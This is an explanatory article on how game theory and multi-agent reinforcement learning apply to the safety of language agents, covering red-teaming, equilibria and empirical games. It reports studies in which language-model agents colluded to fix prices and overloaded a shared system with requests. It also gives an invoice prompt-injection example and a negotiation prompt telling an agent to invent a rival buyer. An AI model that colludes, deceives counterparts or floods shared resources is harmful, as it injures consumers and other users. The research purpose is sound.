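# Game theory and reinforcement learning for the safety of language-model agents

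## What do game theory and reinforcement learning say about interacting agents?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on what the others choose. Mathematicians and economists developed it during the twentieth century to analyse parlour games, markets and military conflict. Reinforcement learning, which came from computer science, trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores more often. AI safety researchers now use the two together because the programs they study increasingly act among people and other programs that respond to them.

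Many of those programs are language agents. A language model takes in text and produces more text; a language agent is a language model that pursues a task in steps, using messages and tools. It might answer a company's mail, run code, compare prices or hand part of a job to another agent. It encounters users with their own aims, attackers who want it to misbehave, and agents that work for somebody else. All of them can observe what it does and change their behavior in response.

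### Opponents who adapt

Developers commonly look for a model's faults by red-teaming, or deliberately attacking it. One team attacks a finished model and collects the prompts that succeeded, and another team then trains the model to resist them. In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Natasha Jaques objects that this training treats the user as a fixed part of the environment, although real users adapt to the model. In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) added that searching for attacks against an unchanging model keeps finding the same few, so the collection stays narrow and the model remains vulnerable to new attacks. The proposed remedy is to train an attacker and a defender together, so that the attacker must find new attacks as the defender learns to resist the old ones. A theorem describes what the defender could guarantee if this training reached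 a stable point.

Other agents pose the same difficulty that users do. Hammond, Chan and colleagues observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* said that developers do not train language agents for strategic interactions with competing or hostile agents, and still listed this as an open challenge.

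Testing against a fixed opponent can hide large differences in how programs perform against an opponent trained to beat them. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Michael Littman trained programs to play a simple version of soccer with five moves on a four-by-five grid. One program practised for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random, and then won 99.4 per cent of its games against that opponent. Littman then froze the program and trained a challenger to beat it. The frozen program won none of the 5,500 games that followed. A second program practised against the same random opponent, but used a learning rule that assumes the worst about what the other side will do. It won 99.3 per cent of its games against the random opponent and 35 per cent against a challenger trained to beat it. A fixed set of attack prompts can hide a similar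 difference between language models, though the rates from this simple game should not be applied to them.

### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how much the agents' objectives agree. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share an objective. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ but overlap, so some available outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, typically because it harms those outside the group, as when sellers keep prices high.

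In an experiment on miscoordination, one copy of GPT-3.5 was trained on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experimenters created the conflict themselves, so the size of the gap matters less than the fact that the pair failed even though each copy correctly followed a sensible convention.

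Their example of conflict comes from Piatti and colleagues, who let groups of language models share a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapse in only 54 per cent of cases. Their example of collusion is the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations. Those algorithms were not language models, and nobody needed to instruct them to collude. An adaptive program can learn that high prices are profitable when its rival's program matches them.

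The language models in these studies are several generations old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. Hammond and colleagues expect progress to affect the three failures differently. Better communication and reasoning about others should reduce miscoordination. But conflict and collusion arise from the agents' objectives, so more capable agents may produce worse outcomes. Making every agent faithful to its owner is not enough, because faithful agents inherit their owners' conflicts.

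### Games and equilibria

To analyse how agents interact, a modeller first describes the situation as a game. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of the field around the four elements of a game: players, strategies, payoffs and information. The players are whoever makes choices that affect the result. A payoff is the number the modeller assumes a player is trying to maximise. Information is what each player knows when it chooses. A strategy is a complete plan for every situation the player might face. In chess, for example, a strategy for White would settle White's move in every position where it is White's turn (Forgó, 2004, *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*). In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed, and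 reward is the payoff in training. An agent's policy is its strategy in the game.

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, explain that if all the players revealed their equilibrium strategies at once, none would want to reconsider. John Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random among their options.

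A game can have several equilibria. Everyone driving on the left is one and everyone driving on the right is another, so two well-trained drivers can still collide if they learned different ones. This is much less of a problem in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, because, as Nash noted, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

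Security problems are often zero-sum. Suppose an attacker can try to reach a system by route 1 or route 2, and a defender can guard only one of them. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. An attack on the guarded route does no harm. An attack on the unguarded route does 6 units of harm if it is route 1 and 3 units if it is route 2. The attacker wants to maximize the harm and the defender wants to minimize it.

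| Harm done | Defender guards route 1 | Defender guards route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes route 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Attacker takes route 2 | 3 | 0 |

No predictable choice is stable here. If the defender always guards route 1, the attacker takes route 2 and causes harm of 3. If the attacker always takes route 2, the defender guards it and leaves route 1 unguarded. Both sides therefore have to randomise, like a penalty taker and a goalkeeper.

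Let q be the probability that the defender guards route 1. An attack on route 1 succeeds with probability 1 − q and does expected harm 6(1 − q). An attack on route 2 succeeds when the defender is at route 1, and does expected harm 3q. The attacker will choose the route with the larger expected harm, so the defender does best by making the two values equal. Setting 6(1 − q) = 3q gives q = 2/3, and the expected harm is 2 on either route.

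We can calculate the attacker's strategy the same way. Let p be the probability of an attack on route 1. If the defender guards route 1, expected harm is 3(1 − p); if the defender guards route 2, it is 6p. Both equal 2 when p = 1/3. The attacker uses the more damaging route only a third of the time, because the defender watches it more closely.

The attacker can thus secure an expected harm of at least 2 whatever the defender does, and the defender can hold it to 2 whatever the attacker does. This makes 2 the value of the game, a gain for the attacker and an equal loss for the defender. John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that the amounts the two sides can guarantee are always equal in finite zero-sum games if players can randomise. Émile Borel had tried to prove this and had come to doubt it.

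A defender who tosses a fair coin instead does worse, because the attacker can then take route 1 and cause an expected harm of 3, which is 1 more than the value of the game. A strategy's exploitability is the amount that opponents could gain by best-responding to it. Littman built his challengers to expose the exploitability of learned strategies.

In the games so far, neither side sees the other's choice before choosing. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy first, and a follower sees the commitment and best-responds to it. A developer who releases a model and leaves attackers to probe it is roughly in the leader's position. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) gives a small example in which the leader gains by committing first. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column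 player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player more than Up in either column. A column player who expects Down answers with Left, and the row player gets 2. If the row player can commit to Up, the column player's best response becomes Right, and the row player gets 3. The commitment works only because the column player believes it, since a row player who could switch back to Down at the last moment would do so. In the two-route game, committing first to the probabilities neither helps nor hurts the defender, because an attacker who knows that the defender guards route 1 two times in three still expects to do harm of 2. Revealing which route will be guarded tonight would hurt the defender, because the attacker could then get through every time.

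### The prisoner's dilemma

Most dealings between agents are not zero-sum, and an equilibrium can then be bad for everyone. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, with these payoffs:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, and the same holds for the column player. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although it gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation would give each player 3.

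The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that any payoffs in the same order produce the dilemma. A player needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that it should defect, not what the other player wants or whether the other player is rational. Better reasoning doesn't remove the dilemma, because a player who reasons perfectly about a single round still defects. Two companies whose agents share an overloaded web service face this dilemma if each gains by sending more than its share of requests but both suffer when the service slows down.

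Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the Rand Corporation in 1950 to test Nash's new idea of equilibrium, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. According to Holt and Roth, players in that experiment and many later ones often cooperated at least some of the time. Repeated play helps explain this, because a player can respond to a defection in a later round. The equilibrium is still useful because it shows that cooperation in a single round depends on something other than the payoffs.

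### Learning in a game

The payoffs in the games above were given, but a learning agent usually has to discover what rewards its actions bring through experience over many steps. The standard mathematical model of a single learner consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the rewards, and fixed probabilities of moving from one situation to the next. Littman pointed out that this model can include other agents only as part of the environment, with behaviour that never changes.

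Lloyd Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, had already described a more general model, in which a game moves from state to state and the players' joint choices determine both the immediate payoffs and the probability of each next state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit Shapley with the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman brought this model, also known as the Markov game, into machine learning. It remains the usual setting for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several policies learn from reward while each is part of the others' environment.

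The policy-gradient method is a common way to learn from reward. The learner's policy assigns probabilities to actions, and these depend on adjustable numbers, which in a language model are its weights. The learner acts many times under its current policy and records the reward. It then adjusts the numbers by a small step along the gradient, the direction of change that would raise expected reward fastest. This makes actions more probable if they led to more reward than usual and less probable if they led to less. The learner then collects fresh experience and repeats.

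In the two-route game, expected harm is 6p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)q. When the attacker raises p slightly, harm changes at the rate 6 − 9q, so the attacker shifts towards route 1 whenever the defender guards it less than two thirds of the time. When the defender raises q slightly, harm falls at the rate 9p − 3, so the defender shifts towards route 1 whenever the attacker uses it more than a third of the time. If q starts at one half and p at one third, the attacker moves towards route 1, the defender follows, q passes two thirds, and the attacker turns back towards route 2. As each side learns, it changes what the other should learn. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this problem, called non-stationarity, among the field's long-standing problems. If both sides take small steps at the same time, they circle the equilibrium, and the basic method does not make them settle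 there.

### Predicting, training and proving

Shoham and colleagues identified five distinct agendas in research on multi-agent learning and complained that researchers seldom stated which one they were pursuing. For the safety of language agents, it helps to distinguish at least three uses of the theory, because each needs a different kind of evidence.

Researchers who use an equilibrium to predict behaviour have to compare it with what agents actually do. Holt and Roth describe laboratory games in which people soon settle on the equilibrium and others in which it remains a poor predictor. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to throw each shape a third of the time, yet Shoham and colleagues remark that the winners of the world championships never play that way. They trust equilibrium least when the set of possible strategies is immense, as it is for an agent that can write any message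 and call any tool. There is also less evidence about such agents than the number of publications suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that studies of strategic behaviour have typically given a plain model a script as its prompt, without tools.

Using a game to train a model relies less on the theory. The game produces experience and reward, as in Jaques's proposal to let attacker and defender improve against each other. This may make the model safer even if the two never reach an equilibrium. Researchers can test whether it does by attacking the trained model with methods that were not used in training.

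A proof shows what must be true of a game as it has been written down. The bound of 2 in the two-route game holds however the attacker behaves, but it assumes that there are only two routes, that the harms are 6 and 3, and that the attacker doesn't learn which route the defender has picked. If there were also an unguarded third route with harm 10, the algebra would still be correct, but the bound would be useless. The equilibrium strategy's protection against any opponent is also specific to zero-sum games. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who keeps left has no protection against one who keeps right.

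## How is a deployment of language agents written down as a game?

The bound in the two-route game depended on someone having listed the right routes and harms, but real deployments don't come with such a list. Suppose a company uses a language agent to read and pay invoices, and a fraudster sends one with a hidden instruction to change the bank details. An analyst could treat this as a game between the agent and the fraudster, between the company and the fraudster, or between the model's developer and everyone who might attack it. Each version can have a different equilibrium, even though the software is the same.

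### Who plays, and for what

*Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) describes cybersecurity as a game among attackers, defenders and users. Users are separate players because a careless employee can unintentionally let an attacker in. Whether the language agent is also a player depends on the question being studied. If its weights and instructions are fixed, it is part of the environment, and the players are the people around it. If it adapts during a conversation, or its developer will retrain it in response to attacks, its policy can change, and the analyst has to include whoever or whatever changes it as a player.

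Agents with the same owner can still be separate players with different payoffs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that a single organisation configures and deploys. For example, a personnel agent might rely on an IT agent to give a new employee access and on a finance agent to set up the salary. Each agent can do what is best for its own task and still leave the company with a poor result, so giving all three the company's payoff would misrepresent their incentives. The paper therefore lists mixed motives among the failures to look for even under one owner.

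In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and players are assumed to randomise independently. This describes copies of one model poorly. Copies share their weights, so retraining changes all of them at once. An input that misleads one copy may well mislead the others, so three copies that check the same payment do not provide three independent checks.

When users follow a model's advice, the players may be the models rather than the users. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) analyses a "meta-game" whose players are the models, each of which instructs the people who consult it. If a model's payoff is its share of the users in one role multiplied by that role's payoff, the equilibria among the models produce exactly the mixed Nash equilibria of the original game, so the analyst can treat either models or users as the players. The choice matters when one model advises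 both sides. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two users earn the most between them if both cooperate, so a model that counts both payoffs has a reason to recommend cooperation, though neither user alone has a reason to cooperate. The paper proves that a model with a large enough share of users can do better than recommending defection throughout. However, that model gets a lower payoff than its rival in every equilibrium, presumably because the rival's users can defect against people who cooperate.

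Some payoffs in research on language agents are measurable, such as profit in a simulated market. Others come from a formula that the researchers wrote, or from a judge model that scores the finished conversation. For agents with mixed motives, Hao and colleagues give the formula αv + (1 − α)w, where v is the agent's own payoff, w is a payoff that the group shares, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures self-interest. An analyst can set α in a simulation, but has to infer it from the agent's behaviour in a deployment.

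Calling a game zero-sum also assumes that one player's gain equals the other's loss. If the company must pay for an investigation as well, it loses more than the fraudster gains. A cautious analyst can still solve the zero-sum game in which the fraudster wants only to hurt the company. The solution protects the company whatever the fraudster actually wants, but it may be stricter than necessary.

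### A conversation as a stochastic game

In Shapley's stochastic games, every player sees the current state, but the parties to a conversation usually see only part of it. A partially observable stochastic game therefore adds a rule that determines what each player observes.

| Part of the game | Symbol | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1, …, N | The agent and the sender of the invoice |
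| State | s | The mailbox, the payment records, what each side has noted down, and whether the sender is honest |
| Actions | aᵢ | Send a message, call a tool, or wait |
| Transition | P(s′ given s, a) | What the mail server and the bank's software do with those actions |
| Observations | oᵢ | The agent sees mail and tool results; the sender sees replies and whether money arrives |
| Rewards | rᵢ(s, a) | For the agent, a gain for each correct payment and a larger loss for each fraudulent one |

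As in Shapley's model, the state s and the joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N) determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state s′. Each player then receives a new observation. A player's payoff is the expected sum of its rewards, either over a fixed number of steps or with later rewards discounted. Its policy can depend only on what that player has seen and done so far. Zhu writes the model in nearly the same way, but gives each player a private "type", such as honest or hostile. In the table, the sender's type is a part of the state that never changes.

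The sender mails an invoice while the agent waits. This changes the mailbox, which is part of the state. The agent observes the text but not the sender's type. It calls a tool that looks up the supplier's usual bank account, and the result is its next observation. It can then pay, refuse, or write back for confirmation. Turn-taking requires no change to the model, because a player can only wait when it is another player's turn.

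The look-up tool has no aims, so it is part of the transition function rather than a player. A tool that returns a web page is harder to classify, because an attacker may have written the page. If so, the attacker is a player who moved before the conversation began, and an analyst who treats the page as neutral data leaves that player out of the game.

It helps to distinguish complete information from full observability, although Hao and colleagues treat them as one case. Poker players have complete information because they know the rules and everyone's payoffs, but they lack full observability because they cannot see each other's cards. The invoice agent lacks both, since it does not know what the sender wants and cannot see the sender's notes. Many solution methods also assume perfect recall, which means that a player never forgets what it has seen and done. An agent that drops the start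 of a long conversation from its working text breaks this assumption.

### Tokens, messages or whole policies

The definition leaves open how much text counts as one action. The smallest unit is the token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. Treating each token as an action matches exactly how the model generates text. It also suits training, because policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of tokens and need only samples of play. But it makes solving a game by enumeration infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens.

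A coarser description treats a whole message as one action and sorts messages into a few kinds, such as firm offers and requests for proof. The game may then be small enough to solve, but somebody has to choose the kinds, and the model has to produce a message of the kind the solution specifies.

In the coarsest description, each player chooses an entire policy before play starts, which may be a prompt, a model or a set of trained weights. Each player makes only one choice, however long the conversation, so the game can be written as a table of payoffs. Hao and colleagues describe the LLM-Nash framework, in which the strategies are prompts that tell the agent how to reason. The equilibria over prompts can differ from the Nash equilibria of the underlying game. In *CoopEval*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the strategies are whole models. Six models played every match-up in games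 such as the prisoner's dilemma, and the paper then simulated populations in which models that earned higher payoffs became more common.

An equilibrium rules out profitable changes only among the choices the analyst included in the game. If those choices are prompts, neither owner can gain by switching prompts, but either agent might still gain by lying in a single message. A table of whole policies also leaves out the order of moves. Suppose a seller's agent threatens to break off talks, and the buyer's agent gives in. The table shows a good result for the seller whether or not the agent would have carried out the threat. To check whether it would have, the analyst needs a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which play is optimal after every possible sequence of earlier moves, and that requires a description of the moves.

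### Solving a dialogue

*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) showed how to turn a dialogue into a game that existing algorithms could solve. Two language models arranged a meeting, traded fruit or held a debate. A player's action was an instruction, chosen from a short list, about which day to propose, which tone to take or which style of argument to use. A model then wrote the message. Because the same instruction can produce different texts, the wording counted as a chance event. At the end, another model worked out each side's payoff. This gave a finite tree of possible conversations.

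Gemp and colleagues solved the tree with counterfactual regret minimisation. The algorithm goes through the game repeatedly, records at each decision how much better every alternative would have done, and shifts probability towards the alternatives that would have done better. They averaged the results over 200 generated games of each kind. When neither player followed the solver, a player who started following it gained 0.106 in the debates and just under 0.04 in the other two settings. When both followed it, the gain from switching to anything else on the list was only 0.024 in the debates and about 0.01 elsewhere.

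These gains assume that the messages match the instructions and that the judge is right. In the debates, a separate model identified the intended style as the most likely one in 75 of 100 messages. Computation was a further limit, since every branch of the tree needs another call to a model. A small network, trained to imitate the solver, avoids solving each new game from scratch. In equilibrium, owners choosing between this network and an unguided model would pick the network about 76 per cent of the time for trading fruit, but only 44 per cent for arranging meetings. The PaLM 2 models in these experiments are now several generations old, so the work matters mainly for its method.

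In later work, *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has language models write whole policies as readable computer code. *Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) keeps natural dialogue and studies decoy agents that pose as victims to waste a phone scammer's time. At each turn the scammer picks one of ten tactics, such as urgency or reassurance, and the decoy picks one of ten others, such as delay or counter-questioning. The scammer's score rises steeply as it obtains card details and falls as time passes, and the decoy's score is the negative of the scammer's.

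Basta and colleagues simulated 100 calls with each of three models, using the same model on both sides. For each pair of tactics, they averaged the scammer's score over the turns in which the pair occurred, and solved the resulting table as a game. The value of the game was 0 for DeepSeek, 0.067 for GPT-4 and 0.978 for Mixtral, where a positive value favours the scammer.

Those values have three weaknesses. Basta and colleagues wrote the scoring formula by hand because they had no data on real scammers' decisions, and they acknowledge that other parameters could give other equilibria. The score at each turn also reflects everything the decoy has revealed so far, so averaging these scores penalizes a tactic that tends to come late in a call for earlier disclosures. Finally, Mixtral has no recorded use of two of the ten tactics in the scammer's role, so 20 of the 100 cells have no data, and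 the solution can depend on the number used to fill them.

### Estimating a game from simulations

The more general method is empirical game-theoretic analysis, which researchers have applied to auctions, markets and computer security for over twenty years. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey it. The analyst needs a program that can simulate the interaction, but no formula for the payoffs. The procedure is:

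1. Pick a few policies for each player.
2. Simulate every combination of those policies many times.
3. Average each player's payoffs in each combination, and enter the averages in a table.
4. Solve the table for its equilibria.

The base game is the full game, with every policy the players could use. The restricted game allows only the chosen policies, and the table of averages is an estimate of this game.

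Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with three bidders in a series of auctions. Each bidder can offer 30, 50 or 70 per cent of what the next item would add to the value of its winnings. This gives 27 combinations, but the bidders are interchangeable, so only ten had to be simulated. The researchers simulated each of these 10,000 times and found a single equilibrium, in which everyone bids 30 per cent. Without such a shortcut, the work grows very quickly, because n players choosing among k policies produce kⁿ combinations.

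Here is a smaller example with language agents. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate a price, and each owner chooses one of three prompts, which tell the agent to insist on its first offer, split the difference or concede quickly. The payoff is the share of the available gain that the owner gets, between 0 and 1, and it is 0 for both if the talks fail. Suppose the simulations give these averages, with the buyer's payoff first:

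| | Seller insists | Seller splits | Seller concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer insists | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.48, 0.30 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| Buyer splits | 0.30, 0.48 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| Buyer concedes | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Whatever the other side does, conceding is worse than splitting, so neither owner should choose it. If neither concedes, insisting is also worse than splitting, so the only equilibrium of the estimated table is for both to split.

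The averages contain sampling error, and the buyer gets only 0.02 more by splitting (0.50) than it would by insisting (0.48). We can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many runs are enough. If n independent results all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from the true mean by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

The table has nine pairings with two payoffs each, or 18 entries. By the union bound, the probability that at least one entry is wrong by ε or more is at most the sum of the 18 separate bounds, 36e^(−2nε²). To get all 18 entries within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, the analyst sets ε = 0.05 and requires this sum to be at most 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln(720) / (2 × 0.05²), which rounds up to 1,316 runs per pairing. Each run supplies a payoff for both players, so the whole table takes 9 × 1,316 = 11,844 runs.

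The two payoffs from one negotiation depend on each other. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) points out that a union bound still holds, provided that separate runs are independent. An earlier bound, in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018), multiplies probabilities as if all the payoffs were independent, and would save only four runs per pairing. Independence between runs matters more in practice, and it fails if the agents remember earlier negotiations.

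If the payoffs in an estimated table are each off by at most ε, an equilibrium of the table is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true restricted game, which means that no player can gain more than 2ε by changing policy alone. The bound is 2ε because the table may overstate the payoff of the equilibrium policy by up to ε and understate the payoff of the alternative by up to ε. In the example, the buyer's true payoff could be 0.45 for splitting and 0.53 for insisting, so switching to insisting would gain 0.08. With errors of at most 0.05, no such gain can exceed 0.1, so it is a 0.1-equilibrium for both players to split.

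Halving the error from 0.05 to 0.025 takes four times as many runs. If the error stays at 0.05 but each player has ten policies instead of three, the number of runs per pairing rises only to 1,798, but there are 100 pairings, so the total is 179,800. When Wellman and colleagues estimated 100 random auction games, samples of 100 runs per combination produced many false equilibria, which steadily disappeared as the samples grew towards 1,000.

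### When a fourth policy is allowed

Suppose the seller's owner thinks of a fourth prompt, which tells the agent to invent a rival buyer and a deadline. Against a buyer's agent that splits the difference, this prompt earns the seller 0.90. The seller can gain 0.40 by switching to it, so the 0.1-equilibrium no longer holds.

The calculation left out the fourth prompt, just as the calculation for the earlier game left out the unguarded third route. All 11,844 runs used the original three prompts, and more runs with those prompts would not have corrected the omission.

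Wellman and colleagues note that the most a player can gain by switching away from a given set of strategies never falls when more alternatives become available. Apart from sampling error, the gain measured in a restricted game is therefore a lower limit on how exploitable the strategies are in the base game, but safety claims need an upper limit. Analysts respond by searching for a policy that beats the current equilibrium, adding it to the table and solving again. The assurance this gives depends on how good the search is.

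### Language agents that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) used empirical game-theoretic analysis to ask whether sellers would rationally choose pricing agents that collude. Two agents repeatedly set prices for competing products and could see each other's past prices. A strategy for the language agents combined a prompt with a history of earlier play. One prompt told the agent to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it. The histories came from games against a copy of the model, against a trained pricing program that colluded but was hard to exploit, or against tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's last move. Some agents had no history.

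Luo and colleagues chose six of 24 combinations, all using GPT5-mini. They simulated the pairings in 40 runs of 50 rounds, with four possible prices. Two strategies each formed an equilibrium when both sellers used the same one. One combined the prediction prompt with the tit-for-tat history, and the other had no special prompt but had a history with the colluding program. Both strategies earned nearly as much against themselves and each other as they would have under perfect collusion. The agent with neither prompt nor history charged the competitive price unless the game started from collusive prices.

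Forty runs are far too few for the kind of guarantee in the negotiation example. With 36 payoffs to estimate, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees accuracy only to within about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. But that bound allows for results that vary across the whole scale, and the results here varied much less. Against the equilibrium mixture of the two collusive strategies, each of the other four strategies earned less than the collusive ones by five to ten times the reported margin of error, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the collusion.

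The choice of strategies is a more serious limitation, and Luo and colleagues confine their conclusion to the set they selected. In their experiments with simpler learning programs, one set of ten strategies had an equilibrium that reached about 70 per cent of full collusion. When they changed the set to include programs that began with more pessimistic estimates of future profit, the equilibria they found used only those programs, and collusion fell. A similar addition could change the result for the language agents. Even within the six strategies, the finding concerns what sellers would choose if they could pick their agents' histories. Without a history, GPT5-mini mostly competed, so the finding is not evidence that it colludes by default.

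## Do language agents behave as equilibrium analysis predicts?

Unlike GPT5-mini without a history, other general-purpose models have colluded almost from the first round, also without training for the game. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a market in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and each had to maximise its own profit. Groups with a private message channel began to collude almost immediately. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the groups had agreed on minimum prices. Groups without a direct channel saw one another's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny.

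In two other experiments, the agents failed to cooperate when cooperation would have helped them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which cut everyone's reward. In the other, Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. Agents with no other way to coordinate wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

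That is about one accepted job for every 20,500 requests, but an agent could request the same job many times, so the ratio does not show what share of jobs failed. Anthropic does not say how many jobs the system could have handled, which models took part, or how many times it ran any of the three experiments. The experiments are evidence that such behaviour occurs, but they provide little evidence of how common it is.

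### One market, many equilibria

The pricing experiment is a version of the Bertrand game. Several sellers offer the same product and set their prices at the same time. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, and sellers who tie for the lowest price share the sales. If the game lasts one round, any price well above cost is unstable, because a seller can charge slightly less and take the whole market. The equilibrium price is therefore at cost, or a penny or two above it if prices are in whole pennies.

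Repetition changes this, because the other sellers can punish an undercutter later. Suppose n sellers all charge the same high price, at which the market yields a total profit of M per round, so each earns M/n. Let δ be the value a seller puts on a unit of profit in the next round compared with one now. If the market might close, δ also includes the probability that there is a next round. As long as nobody undercuts, each seller's profits are worth

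(M/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = M / (n(1 − δ)).

A seller who undercuts slightly earns almost M once, then nothing if the others respond by charging cost for ever. Undercutting does not pay if M / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. Charging cost is itself an equilibrium of every round, so the threat is credible and the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

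M cancels out of the condition, so sellers who are patient enough to sustain the monopoly price can also sustain any lower price above cost in equilibrium. Charging cost in every round is an equilibrium too. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call the theory of repeated games "an existence theory, not a selection theory" because it doesn't predict which equilibrium sellers will reach.

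The repeated prisoner's dilemma also has more than one equilibrium. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who always cooperates with a cooperative partner earns 3 in every round. If the player defects and the partner never cooperates again, the player earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore stable if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.5, where δ is the discount factor. But defecting in every round is also an equilibrium for both players, however patient they are.

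A known final round removes most of these possibilities. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015) likewise finds fierce competition in the one-shot and finitely repeated pricing games, and collusion only when the game has no fixed end.

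Anthropic's price floors and its mutual defection are thus both compatible with equilibrium, but analysts could not have predicted either from the payoffs alone. Private messages don't change the payoffs or the threshold, but they can help the sellers settle on one of the many prices that the threshold allows. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion by themselves, because sellers in a fully competitive market would match too. The gap between the common price and cost is more informative.

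To test the threshold directly, researchers could fix the probability of another round, vary the number of sellers, and check whether collusion breaks down at the predicted number. Anthropic reported collusion in its markets without giving a value for δ, so its result cannot confirm or refute the figure of 0.875 for eight sellers. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, lists the number of competitors first among the factors relevant to collusion. Differences in patience also matter in the model of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), where the less patient seller has the stronger incentive to undercut. If eight sellers share the profit equally, one seller with δ below 0.875 is enough to make collusion unstable.

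### What keeps prices high

Language agents can reach high prices without private messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices repeatedly, with no way to communicate except through those prices. Each agent's instructions were to maximise long-term profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or price wars, or of the competitor being a computer program. The agents quickly reached prices well above the one-shot equilibrium. Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version that the result also holds for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

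Two instruction texts that differed in only a few lines both led the agents to set high prices. The first repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and the second mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Under the first, profits came close to what a monopolist who owned both firms would earn, and the agents wrote more about avoiding price wars in their reasoning.

To find out whether that reasoning affected the prices, Fish and colleagues reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the agent's latest reasoning with a passage advising against price wars, taken from another session. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the change. A separate analysis of the price data found that agents answered a rival's low price with low prices for several rounds, and that this response gradually faded. This resembles the punishment in the repeated-game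 equilibrium but is milder. It remains unknown what in the models' general training makes them wary of price wars.

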